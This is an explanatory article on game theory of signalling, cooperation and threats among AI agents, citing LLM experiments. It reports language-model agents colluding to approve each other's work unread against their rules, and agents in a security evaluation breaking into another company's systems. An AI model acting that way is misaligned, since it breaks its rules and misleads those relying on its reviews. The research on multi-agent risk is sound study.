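# Strategic signalling and coordination among AI agents over long interactions

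## Agents, signals and interaction over time

Strategic signalling and coordination among AI agents is a topic in both game theory and AI safety. It concerns programs that repeatedly interact with the same counterparts, keep some record of what happened, and influence one another through messages and actions. Examples include pricing software in a shared market and copies of a language model that divide up a job. Game theorists worked out much of the relevant mathematics for people, firms and states long before such programs existed. Whether the programs behave as the mathematics predicts is mostly an experimental question.

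In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran ten pairs of agents, all using the same language model, through ten episodes of a peer-review game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed. In each episode, both agents solve their own task, such as checking code for bugs, and then accept or reject the other's answer. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. Logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but the messages in one episode hold only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting. After each episode, the agents see whether their verdicts were correct, with ten points for each correct verdict, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

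No agent accepted in the first episode. Both agents accepted in one of the ten pairs in the second episode, two in the third, six in the fourth, seven in the fifth and all ten in the sixth. From the seventh episode to the tenth, both agents approved each other's work without reading it in 39 of 40 cases. The points explain most of this. The other agent's answer was right about 87% of the time, so an agent could expect 1.3 points for rejecting it, as the rule required, and 8.7 for accepting it. By the fourth episode one agent had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Over the whole run, 26 of the 200 answers were wrong, and the reviewers approved 21 of those.

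A tester who ran one agent through one episode would have seen perfect obedience. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers do roughly this. They write that today's systems are "developed and tested in isolation", although these systems will soon interact. The peer-review game is better evidence against testing for only one episode than against testing only one agent, because an agent's points for its own verdict did not depend on what the other agent decided. A long test with a scripted partner might therefore have brought out much of the same drift. The coordination game below is a cleaner example of failures that no test of a single agent could reveal, however long.

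### What an agent carries from one episode to the next

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and keeps some memory across steps. A language model on its own only turns text into text, so a developer writes a program around it. The program describes the situation and the possible actions, prompts the model for the next action, carries it out (runs the code, sends the message, submits the price) and adds the result to the text of the next prompt. Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. Experimenters often use the word for any program built this way.

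In the usual design, the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while the agent runs, and only the text given to the model changes. The simplest form of memory is the transcript, the full record of messages, actions and results. Processing a long transcript at every step is slow and expensive, so many agents also keep notes, short texts in which the model sums up an episode. Other designs store older material outside the model and retrieve the passages that seem relevant. The agents in the peer-review game had the transcript and the notes. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts memory by function into factual, experiential and working memory. The note about the missing log is experiential because it records a lesson from past episodes, in this case a bad one, that shapes later choices.

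A reinforcement-learning agent stores the effects of its past in its parameters. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters so that actions with high rewards become more likely in similar situations. In the simplest designs, the parameters form a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action, and each new result changes an entry slightly. If the agent raises its price, an observer can see from the table that the high price now has the larger number in that situation, but not why.

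Saying that an agent "learned" to collude can mean two things. When an agent learns by training, experience changes the model's parameters, usually over a great many repetitions. When it learns from memory, the parameters stay fixed and experience changes the text that the model processes. The agents in the opening case learned quickly from memory. Luo and colleagues report that an agent gave in after an average of two rejections that the feedback had marked as wrong.

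If a behaviour depends on written memory, an operator can undo it by deleting the whole memory, which returns the agent to its state in episode one. Deleting text does not change behaviour stored in the parameters. Written memory also helps investigators because they can read it, though the reason a model records for a choice may not be what produced that choice.

In practice the two kinds of learning mix. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on language models before release, so a language-model agent already has trained habits when its first episode begins. Some designs also store memory in parameters, so deleting the transcript would not fully reset the agent. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), for example, describes "parametric memory", which encodes information in the parameters of a dedicated memory module.

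### The games behind the experiments

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of choices. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who can each betray the other. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can face the same dilemma. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping its price high, or defect by undercutting it. In each cell below, the first number is station A's payoff and the second is station B's.

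| | B cooperates (high price) | B defects (undercuts) |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (high price)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects (undercuts)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by undercutting, whatever B does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its price high, and 1 instead of 0 if B undercuts too. The same holds for B, so both undercut and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own choice alone, and mutual defection is the only one here. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are conventional. With these values, two stations that took turns undercutting would average 2.5 each, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

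The word "cooperate" takes the players' side. The motorists who buy the petrol would much rather see the stations defect.

In a coordination game, players do best when their choices fit together. Driving is an everyday example, since everyone is safe if all drivers keep left or all keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, and the payoffs favour neither. Two drivers with spotless records, from countries with opposite conventions, can collide the first time they meet. No driving test at home could have revealed the problem, because it lies in the combination of the two drivers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues similarly claim, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, that interaction among AI models causes failures that cannot be reduced to the individual agents.

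The petrol stations, of course, face each other every morning. A repeated game is a single game, the stage game, that the same players play many times, each able to react to what happened before. The number of rounds over which earlier events can influence later choices is the horizon, and the players may know it, not know it, or face no fixed end at all. To compare payoffs at different times, game theorists use a discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, and value a stream of payoffs $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ at

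$$u_0 + \delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 30. $\delta$ can also represent uncertainty about whether the game will continue, rather than impatience. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a station that undercuts today may be worse off later, but only if the horizon and $\delta$ meet certain conditions.

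Repetition also makes behaviour much harder to test. A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play. One round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so ten rounds can unfold in $4^{10}$ ways, a little over a million. A one-round test samples an agent's strategy only at the empty history, before anyone has moved.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is a message or action from which another agent can infer the sender's intentions, information or type (a hidden trait, such as patience or honesty, that affects what the sender will do). Cheap talk is a message that takes no effort or resources to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. It can still be useful, but how useful depends on how far the interests of the two sides agree. A friend who texts that she is waiting at the north entrance has no reason to lie, because she wants to meet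 as much as the recipient does. But suppose two petrol stations will compete only once, tomorrow, and one promises the other that it will keep its price high. The sender gains from undercutting, whatever the other station does, so the promise carries no information.

A signal can still be informative when interests diverge, if imitating it would leave the wrong type of sender worse off. A warranty is the standard everyday example. Suppose a repair costs the manufacturer 100, and that one in twenty good machines breaks down, compared with one in two bad ones. The warranty then costs the maker of good machines an average of 5 per machine, and the maker of bad ones 50. If buyers will pay 20 more for a machine with a warranty, the maker of good machines gains 15 per machine by offering it, while the maker of bad ones loses 30. The warranty works as a signal because of this gap in costs, so buyers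 can learn something about the machine from it even if they trust neither maker's advertising.

Most of what language-model agents write to one another is cheap talk unless something outside the conversation backs it. In the peer-review game, a claim that the code has no bug is cheap talk. The complete log would have given the reviewer evidence to examine, but the message limit prevented the agent from sending it. Agents that meet repeatedly also signal through their actions. A station that doesn't respond to its rival's price cut for a week sends a signal, even if no one intended it.

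### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting agents by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether the people affected want them to cooperate at all. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to fit their actions together, as with the two drivers. Conflict is a failure of cooperation between agents whose goals differ in part. They define it very broadly, as any outcome in such a setting that could be changed to make one agent better off and no other worse off. This covers war, but also their example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide in the evening and cancel the rest. The practice is convenient for the user when one assistant does it, but causes disorder when assistants across a city do.

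Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents, or their measured scores, at the expense of a third party or in breach of the agents' rules. It is tacit if the agents reach it by reacting to each other's behaviour, with no stated agreement. The payoff table alone does not distinguish collusion from welcome cooperation. For example, two petrol stations that avoid undercutting each other, which raises the price of petrol, can have the same payoff table as two fishing crews that limit their catch, which may save the fish.

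Economists usually use "collusion" to describe rivals, firms that have a reason to compete but profit together when they stop. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents can also collude when their interests already coincide, as in the opening case. There, each correct verdict earned points for both agents, whichever of them gave it, so they had no rivalry to overcome, and the harm fell on whoever relied on the reviews. Hammond and colleagues also note that it may be hard to attribute an intent to collude to simple systems. A definition based on effects, like the one above, avoids that question.

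The same authors expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' incentives, because more capable agents may follow those incentives further. They argue for this without measuring it, but the payoffs in the peer-review game are consistent with it, because a reviewer forgoes more points by following the rule when the agents' work is right more often.

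### What each kind of study can establish

A theorem can prove that patient players can sustain cooperation, given assumptions about their payoffs and what they can observe. Many other outcomes are often possible under the same assumptions, and the theorem does not show which one a particular language model will produce, or whether the model acts on its payoffs as the theorem assumes.

Controlled experiments are the best way to answer questions of cause. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) took pairs of agents from the same peer-review game, saved each pair's history once collusion had formed, and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time, such as the reward or one of the partners. Any difference between the resumed runs, beyond chance, is due to that change. The drawback is that such experiments are narrow. The limits Cahyono lists include the use of a single game, a single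 type of task, and agents that can see their whole history. Agents with summarised memory may behave differently.

Simulations give up some of this control for a richer setting, such as an invented crisis between states or a town of many agents that runs for weeks. They can show that a behaviour is possible and suggest how it comes about, but they cannot establish how often it would occur in the real world, because its frequency in the simulation depends on the scenario the researchers wrote. For example, if half the runs of a simulated crisis end in war, that does not mean a real crisis would have a 50% chance of war.

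Observing agents in real computer systems shows that a behaviour occurred and had real consequences. Luo and colleagues begin with a case from July 2026, in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But investigators have only the surviving logs, cannot rerun the event without the suspected cause, and do not know how many other incidents went unnoticed. Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Without such studies, anyone who applies laboratory rates to real deployments is guessing.

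## What game theory predicts about signals and cooperation in long interactions

### When cooperation can last

Two petrol stations that compete only once will undercut each other, whatever they promised beforehand. Suppose instead that they compete every day with no fixed end, and that both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: keep the price high until someone undercuts, then undercut forever. A station that sticks to the rule earns 3 every day, a stream worth $3/(1-\delta)$. A station that undercuts today earns 5 once and 1 on every later day. Sticking to the rule is at least as good if

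$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, so cooperation is stable if

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

The numerator is the one-day gain from undercutting. The denominator is the undercutter's payoff on the day it undercuts minus its daily payoff during punishment. If $\delta$ is the chance of another day, the stations can cooperate as long as $\delta$ is at least one half. The punishment is credible because a station that expects its rival to undercut does best by undercutting too.

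Permanent punishment is harsher than it needs to be. If both stations return to high prices after three days of undercutting, the condition becomes $\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 \ge 1$, and the threshold rises only to about 0.54. Slow detection raises the threshold more. If a station needs two days to notice a price cut, the undercutter earns 5 twice before the punishment starts, and even permanent punishment works only if $\delta$ is at least 0.71.

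### The folk theorem

Patient stations can sustain other arrangements besides high prices every day. Suppose that B undercuts every second day while A always keeps its price high, and that if either station breaks this pattern, both undercut forever. Under the pattern, A averages 1.5 a day and B averages 4. This is a bad deal for A, but permanent undercutting would give it only 1 a day. With payoffs as above, neither station gains by breaking the pattern if $\delta$ is at least about 0.84. So at $\delta = 0.9$, steady cooperation, this alternating pattern and permanent undercutting are all equilibria of the same game.

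The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. James Friedman (1971) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) lowered this threshold to the minmax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. For three or more players, they needed an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. In the petrol game, both thresholds are 1.

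This generality makes the theorem nearly useless for forecasting. The economist Franklin Fisher objected that nobody can learn from it what firms will do, only that costs and demand do not determine their behaviour. Similarly, an analyst could not use it to predict what AI agents will do, even knowing their exact payoffs and patience.

### A known last round

Now suppose that both stations know the road will close after day ten. On day ten, there are no later days to consider, so both undercut. Nothing they do on day nine can change what happens on day ten, so both undercut then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so both undercut from day one. This holds even if the road stays open for a thousand days, and for any discount factor.

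A game with a 90% chance of continuing after each day also lasts ten days on average, and cooperation is stable in it. Telling agents the exact number of rounds therefore gives them a different game from leaving the end open.

Cooperation unravels from a known end only if players can gain by defecting in the last round. In the peer-review game of Luo and colleagues, approving still gave the highest payoff in the last episode, so a known end gave the agents no reason to stop approving. Cooperation can also survive a known end if the stage game has several equilibria, because players can reward earlier cooperation by playing the better equilibrium later.

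Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a small doubt about the other player is enough to stop the unravelling. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982. Say station A thinks there is a 5% chance that B's prices come from a simple program that follows grim trigger to the very end, and a 95% chance that B is an ordinary profit-maximiser. Assume the worst about the ordinary B, that it undercuts from the first day. If A opens with a high price against that B, it loses 1 on the first day and then undercuts as well. Against the program, A can earn 3 a day until the last day and then undercut, which in a game of $n$ days is worth $2(n-1)$ more than undercutting from the start. Opening with a high price pays if

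$$0.05 \times 2(n-1) \;\ge\; 0.95 \times 1$$

which holds from $n = 11$ upwards.

An ordinary B can work this out too. As long as A thinks B might be the program, A keeps its price high, so B benefits from behaving like the program until the end is near. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on how likely A thinks it is that B is the program, but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game both agents cooperate in nearly every round.

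Language-model agents plausibly create this kind of doubt, since a model trained to be helpful may not defect in the last round even if defecting would earn it more. But the result depends on what the players are unsure about. In the same 1986 paper, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a small chance of facing a suitably chosen odd type can support almost any of the folk theorem's outcomes in a long finite game. Doubt can therefore sustain cooperation, but it also brings back the original problem of too many equilibria.

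### Signals that only one type will pay for

A reliable agent has an incentive to prove its reliability at the start. Michael Spence developed the standard model in 1973, using job applicants who acquire education to show employers their ability. The same model applies to agents that sell their services. Suppose a client pays 10 for a job if it thinks the agent is reliable and 4 if it doesn't. The client can't tell the two types apart, but it can ask for unpaid test tasks first. Each task costs a reliable agent 1 and an unreliable agent 2, because the unreliable agent needs more attempts.

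If the client asks for four tasks, a reliable agent spends 4 to gain 6, while an unreliable agent would have to spend 8 for the same 6. Only the reliable agents do the tasks, so the client is right to pay them more. Any requirement between three and six tasks has this effect. Below three, the unreliable agents would do the tasks too, and above six, no agent would. Theorists usually argue for the low end of the range. An unreliable agent could never gain by completing more than three tasks, so a client who sees slightly more than three has no reason to suspect that the agent is unreliable.

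The signal can leave even the reliable agents worse off. If half the agents are reliable and there are no test tasks, the client pays every agent the average, 7. With four test tasks required, reliable agents keep 6 and unreliable ones 4. If one reliable agent skipped the tasks, the client would take it for an unreliable one and pay it only 4.

Like the warranty, the test tasks work only because they cost some agents more than others. Long interaction can make a signal worth more to reliable agents than to unreliable ones, even when all pay the same price. Suppose every agent must pay 20 to register, and the extra 6 per job lasts until the client discovers bad work. A reliable agent that stays for ten jobs earns 60 extra. An unreliable agent caught after two jobs earns only 12 extra, so it won't register.

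### Cheap talk from a biased sender

Cheap talk can still carry information when interests differ a little, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much. In a simple example, a contractor knows what a job will cost, a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The client doesn't know $\theta$ but must set a budget, and wants it to equal $\theta$. The contractor wants it to equal $\theta + 0.1$. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the budget and its ideal.

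Exact reports cannot stay credible. If the client took them at face value, the contractor would add 0.1 to each. If the client then subtracted 0.1, the contractor would add 0.2, and so on. Vague reports can be credible because they don't let the contractor exaggerate a little. If the only words available are "small" and "large", the contractor must either tell the truth or overstate by a lot, and for most jobs a big overstatement would bring a larger budget than even the contractor wants.

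Suppose the contractor says "small" whenever $\theta$ is below some cut $x$, and "large" otherwise. The client's best reply is the middle of each range, $x/2$ after "small" and $(1+x)/2$ after "large". A contractor whose job lies exactly at the cut must find the two budgets equally good, so its ideal, $x + 0.1$, has to lie halfway between them:

$$x + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

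This gives $x = 0.3$ and budgets of 0.15 and 0.65. At the cut, the contractor's ideal budget is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third message would need a second cut. The halfway condition has to hold at every cut, which requires each range to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy this. Three ranges would have lengths $L$, $L+0.4$ and $L+0.8$, which add up to at least 1.2, but the full range has length 1. So at most two distinct messages are possible. A third becomes possible if the bias is below 1/12, and at a bias of 0.25 or more the messages convey no information. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the client ignores everything the contractor says and the contractor, knowing this, says anything.

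With two words, the client's average loss falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.031. The contractor's average loss is 0.041. It would be only 0.010 if the contractor could bind itself to tell the exact truth, so the contractor is also worse off because it isn't believed. Repetition can help if the client learns the true cost after each job, because an exaggeration today then puts later contracts at risk. The contractor then faces the same kind of trade-off as a petrol station tempted to undercut.

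### How signals get their meaning

In the games discussed so far, words had meanings before play began. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how a signal could acquire a meaning when nobody has agreed on one. In the simplest version of his signalling game, one agent can see whether a shared server is busy or free, and can leave a mark, X or Y. The other sees only the mark and either waits or starts its job. Both gain if the second agent starts when the server is free and waits when it is busy.

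The codes "X for busy, Y for free" and "Y for busy, X for free" are both equilibria. Lewis called such codes signalling systems. The game also has equilibria in which the first agent always leaves the same mark and the second ignores it.

Agents can develop a code through simple trial and error. At first both agents act at random and succeed half the time. Suppose their first success comes when the server is free, the first agent leaves Y, and the second starts its job. If each agent now repeats what worked a little more often, the first becomes slightly more likely to leave Y when the server is free, and the second to start its job after seeing Y. They then succeed more than half the time, and each success strengthens the habit. If the first success had come with X, the opposite code would have been more likely. With more than two states, agents can get stuck on a worse code that uses one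 mark for two states.

No one in this example has proposed a code, and an outsider can't tell what the mark Y means just by looking at it. To interpret it, the outsider has to compare the marks with what the first agent saw or what the second agent did next.

### Choosing among equilibria

Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will reach equilibrium selection. For the petrol stations it matters how confident each is in the other. Let $p$ be the probability that A assigns to B following grim trigger, and suppose the only alternative is that B always undercuts. If B follows grim trigger, A gains $(4\delta-2)/(1-\delta)$ by following it too. If B undercuts, A loses 1 on the first day. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if

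$$p \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta}{3\delta-1}$$

| Discount factor | Confidence A needs in B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At the threshold of 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player would choose it only if certain that the other player will cooperate, while at 0.9 even a small chance of that is enough. Similarly, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found in laboratory experiments with people that whether cooperation is an equilibrium matters, but that being an equilibrium is not enough to produce much cooperation.

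Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people often coordinate without communicating by choosing the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Focal points can give players confidence about what others will choose. If two people each have to name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, choosing at random would succeed one time in a hundred. In practice, many people say 1, 50 or 100.

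In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind, taken from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models they analysed most closely were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where what stood out often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less.

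That last result is the best evidence for shared training as a focal point, and it shows that copies of a model can match without strategic reasoning. The chance that two independent copies give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's answers. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, two copies will both give it 64% of the time, even if neither considers what the other will do. Extra reasoning did not help in these tests and sometimes hurt. Aharon and colleagues read one model's logs and found long justifications that ended in rules such as picking the first option in a list, although the order of the list was random. Two copies that follow such a rule will match if they see the options in the same order, but probably won't if the orders differ. The focal point may therefore depend as much on similar prompts as on shared training.

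These were one-shot questions, and for two copies to have the same strategy in a repeated game, they must match on many more choices. Still, if a model tends to open with cooperation, its copies tend to as well, so the $p$ in the table is high even if neither copy has estimated it.

Agents that do reason about their similarity may cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mathematically models agents whose beliefs about their own choices and other agents' choices are linked. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent is choosing at the same moment, although it cannot cause that choice. Let $q$ be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting $q + 5(1-q)$, so cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.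 This calculation is invalid in standard game theory, which holds the other player's choice fixed when comparing one's own options. The mathematics shows that the equilibria change if agents reason this way, but it doesn't establish that language models do.

### Do learning agents reach an equilibrium at all?

All of this assumes that the agents reach some equilibrium, but agents that learn as they play might never reach one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026), an economic theory paper, examines this question for language models. It defines a "reasonably reasoning" agent as one that updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. From some round onwards, the agent's plan for the rest of the game must also always be within a small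 margin $\varepsilon$ of the best plan, judged by its own forecasts.

Kang proves that if all the players are like this and their initial beliefs meet a condition described below, then with probability 1 play eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. "Zero-shot" means that the agents need no extra training for the game.

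The proof builds on work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) and has roughly three steps. First, an agent whose initial beliefs did not rule out what actually happens will learn to forecast the others' play accurately, given enough evidence. Second, once the forecasts are accurate, a plan that is nearly best according to them is nearly best in fact. The agents may still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise, so the third step constructs a true equilibrium that produces almost the same play but differs in those situations.

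Language models choose partly at random, so Kang does not assume that an agent finds the best reply given all its beliefs. The agent can instead draw one hypothesis about its partner at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, and plan as if that hypothesis were true. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss from this shortcut is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. An agent that gives 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another loses at most 0.18, and this bound shrinks as evidence accumulates.

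The assumptions are demanding. The game never ends, every player sees every action, and the proof excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. Initial beliefs must not rule out anything that can happen. For agents that draw hypotheses, the partner's true strategy must be on a finite list, and play must eventually rule out every wrong strategy on the list that would change the agent's plan. The partner may also be learning, as long as its way of learning is fixed from the start. A developer could easily break this condition by replacing the partner's model midway.

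The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, because any equilibrium counts as avoiding failure. That includes permanent undercutting, the tribute, and prices held high at the motorists' expense. The theorem doesn't narrow down the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows, and it sets no limit on how long the agents may take to settle.

In Kang's own experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, played five games 20 times each, for at least 200 rounds. With its reasoning mode switched off, the model ended in some equilibrium in every run of four games and in no run of the fifth, in which a seller can cheat a buyer on quality. Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Near the end of the run, the plain model never followed the pattern, and neither did a version that predicted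 the partner's next move before acting. A third version, in which a program asked the model to guess the partner's strategy and then simulated the consequences of several replies, followed it 99.5% to 100% of the time. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, the third version's rate fell to between 73% and 79%.

The third version implements the theorem almost directly. The surrounding program did the long-range planning, and the prompt supplied the favourable expectation. The experiment shows that a model with this help can carry out a cooperative plan, but it is poor evidence that ordinary agents satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

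*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides more direct evidence from three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained simple statistical predictors to estimate each model's beliefs about its opponent from its internal activity. In repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the models at first revised these beliefs much as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation with correct updating had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly to new evidence. A theorem about long-run play can tolerate mistakes in round 10, but it requires agents that improve with experience, whereas these models became worse at updating their beliefs.

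The models also made poor use of the information they had registered. A program that chose the best reply to a model's own internal belief would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games, partly because the models tended to choose whichever action was labelled "A". Information about the first and most recent rounds was the easiest to extract, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again towards the end. They did not test this against a live opponent.

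In the example prompt, the model had to answer with only the letter of an action, which left it no room to reason in writing. Larger models probably do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

Other studies give more support to the assumption that models act on their beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to take on paid tasks, and found that their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) covers medical screening, forecasts of experimental results and the hidden-role game Werewolf, and concludes that "belief" is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do. However, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that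 models making medical decisions acted on information about the diagnosis that was missing from the probabilities they stated. A partner or overseer who relies on an agent's stated beliefs would miss that information.

The favourable results mostly concern separate decisions, where an agent only has to compare a few options once to act well. Kang's theorem requires agents to make near-optimal plans for an entire future with a partner who reacts to them. The best evidence that a language model can make such plans comes from a version in which a separate program did the planning.

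## What game theory predicts about threats and escalation

### Threats that would hurt their maker

Suppose a chain owns the only petrol station in a town, and a competitor is deciding whether to open another one. If the competitor enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war.

| | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares | 2 | 2 |
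| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain threatens a price war to keep the competitor out. If the competitor believes the threat, its best reply is to stay out, and the chain loses nothing by threatening because it never has to fight. This is a Nash equilibrium, but not a convincing one. Once the competitor has entered, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting, so it will share. A competitor that thinks one step ahead will therefore enter.

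The German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria in 1965 with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point on. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The chain's threat fails this test in the subgame that begins with the competitor's entry, while the threat in grim trigger passes it.

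Repetition can give the chain a reason to fight. Suppose a new competitor considers entering every year, with no fixed end, and competitors stay out as long as the chain has fought every earlier entrant. If the chain ever shares, all later competitors enter. Fighting then costs the chain 2 this year and earns it 3 more in every later year, so fighting is worthwhile if $\delta$ is at least 0.4. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that endless games of this kind also have many other equilibria, as the folk theorem would suggest.

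### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten asked what happens when the number of competitors is known. The chain now has stations in 20 towns. One competitor per town decides in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. In the last town the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares the market. The same backward argument that undoes cooperation before a known last round then applies to every earlier town, so the chain shares there too. Every competitor enters, and the chain earns 40 in total.

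A chain that ignored this argument would probably do better. It could plan to fight in the first 17 towns and stop fighting in the last three. If the plan deters all 17 competitors, the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter and face a price war, it earns 41. Selten accepted the logic of the argument for sharing but expected well-informed players not to follow it, which he attributed to limits on human rationality.

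*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives an explanation that needs only a little doubt about the chain. Competitors think there is a small probability $p$ that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market, perhaps because its costs are unusually low or its owner enjoys being tough. A competitor in Selten's game enters if it thinks a price war is less than 50% likely. In the last town only a strong chain would fight, so the competitor enters if $p$ is below 50%.

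In the second-to-last town, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight, because the last competitor might take it for a strong one. If $p$ is below 1/2, it can't fight every time, because a price war would then tell the last competitor nothing. It can't share every time either. A price war would then prove that the chain is strong, and an ordinary chain would gain by starting one. In equilibrium it fights just often enough for a price war to raise the last competitor's estimate to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a price war is $p$ divided by the overall probability of a price war, so that probability must be $2p$. The second-to-last competitor enters if $2p$ is below 1/2, that is, if $p$ is below 1/4. Each step back from the end halves the threshold, so with $n$ towns left a competitor enters only if

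$$p < \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

With a 10% doubt, the first 17 competitors stay out and entry occurs only in the last three towns, because 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8. An ordinary chain earns 91 on average, the same as it would have earned under Selten's intuitive plan. If a competitor enters when three towns are left, an ordinary chain fights with probability one third. Even if the doubt is one in a thousand, competitors stay out while at least ten towns remain.

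In some other equilibria, a price war makes competitors think the chain is less likely to be strong. Kreps and Wilson exclude these as implausible, which is reasonable but adds an assumption about how competitors interpret what they see. The result could also depend on which kind of odd chain competitors have in mind, a worry that Milgrom and Roberts partly answer. In their model, competitors suspect that the chain might follow a fixed rule, either always to fight or always to share. Reputation still deters entry in the only equilibrium in which all players act rationally throughout.

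Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that reputation can work even when every competitor knows the chain is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it. A competitor may then stay out because the chain still has a reason to impress the others.

### Deterrence and compellence

The chain's threat is meant to keep a competitor from acting. Schelling calls this deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, and uses "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act. He illustrates the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving on, because they would have to choose to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder job, because he has to drive at it so fast that he can't stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

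Each driver tries to leave the other with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid an accident. An army can do the same by burning the bridge behind it. An enemy who expected it to retreat now faces soldiers who have no choice but to fight.

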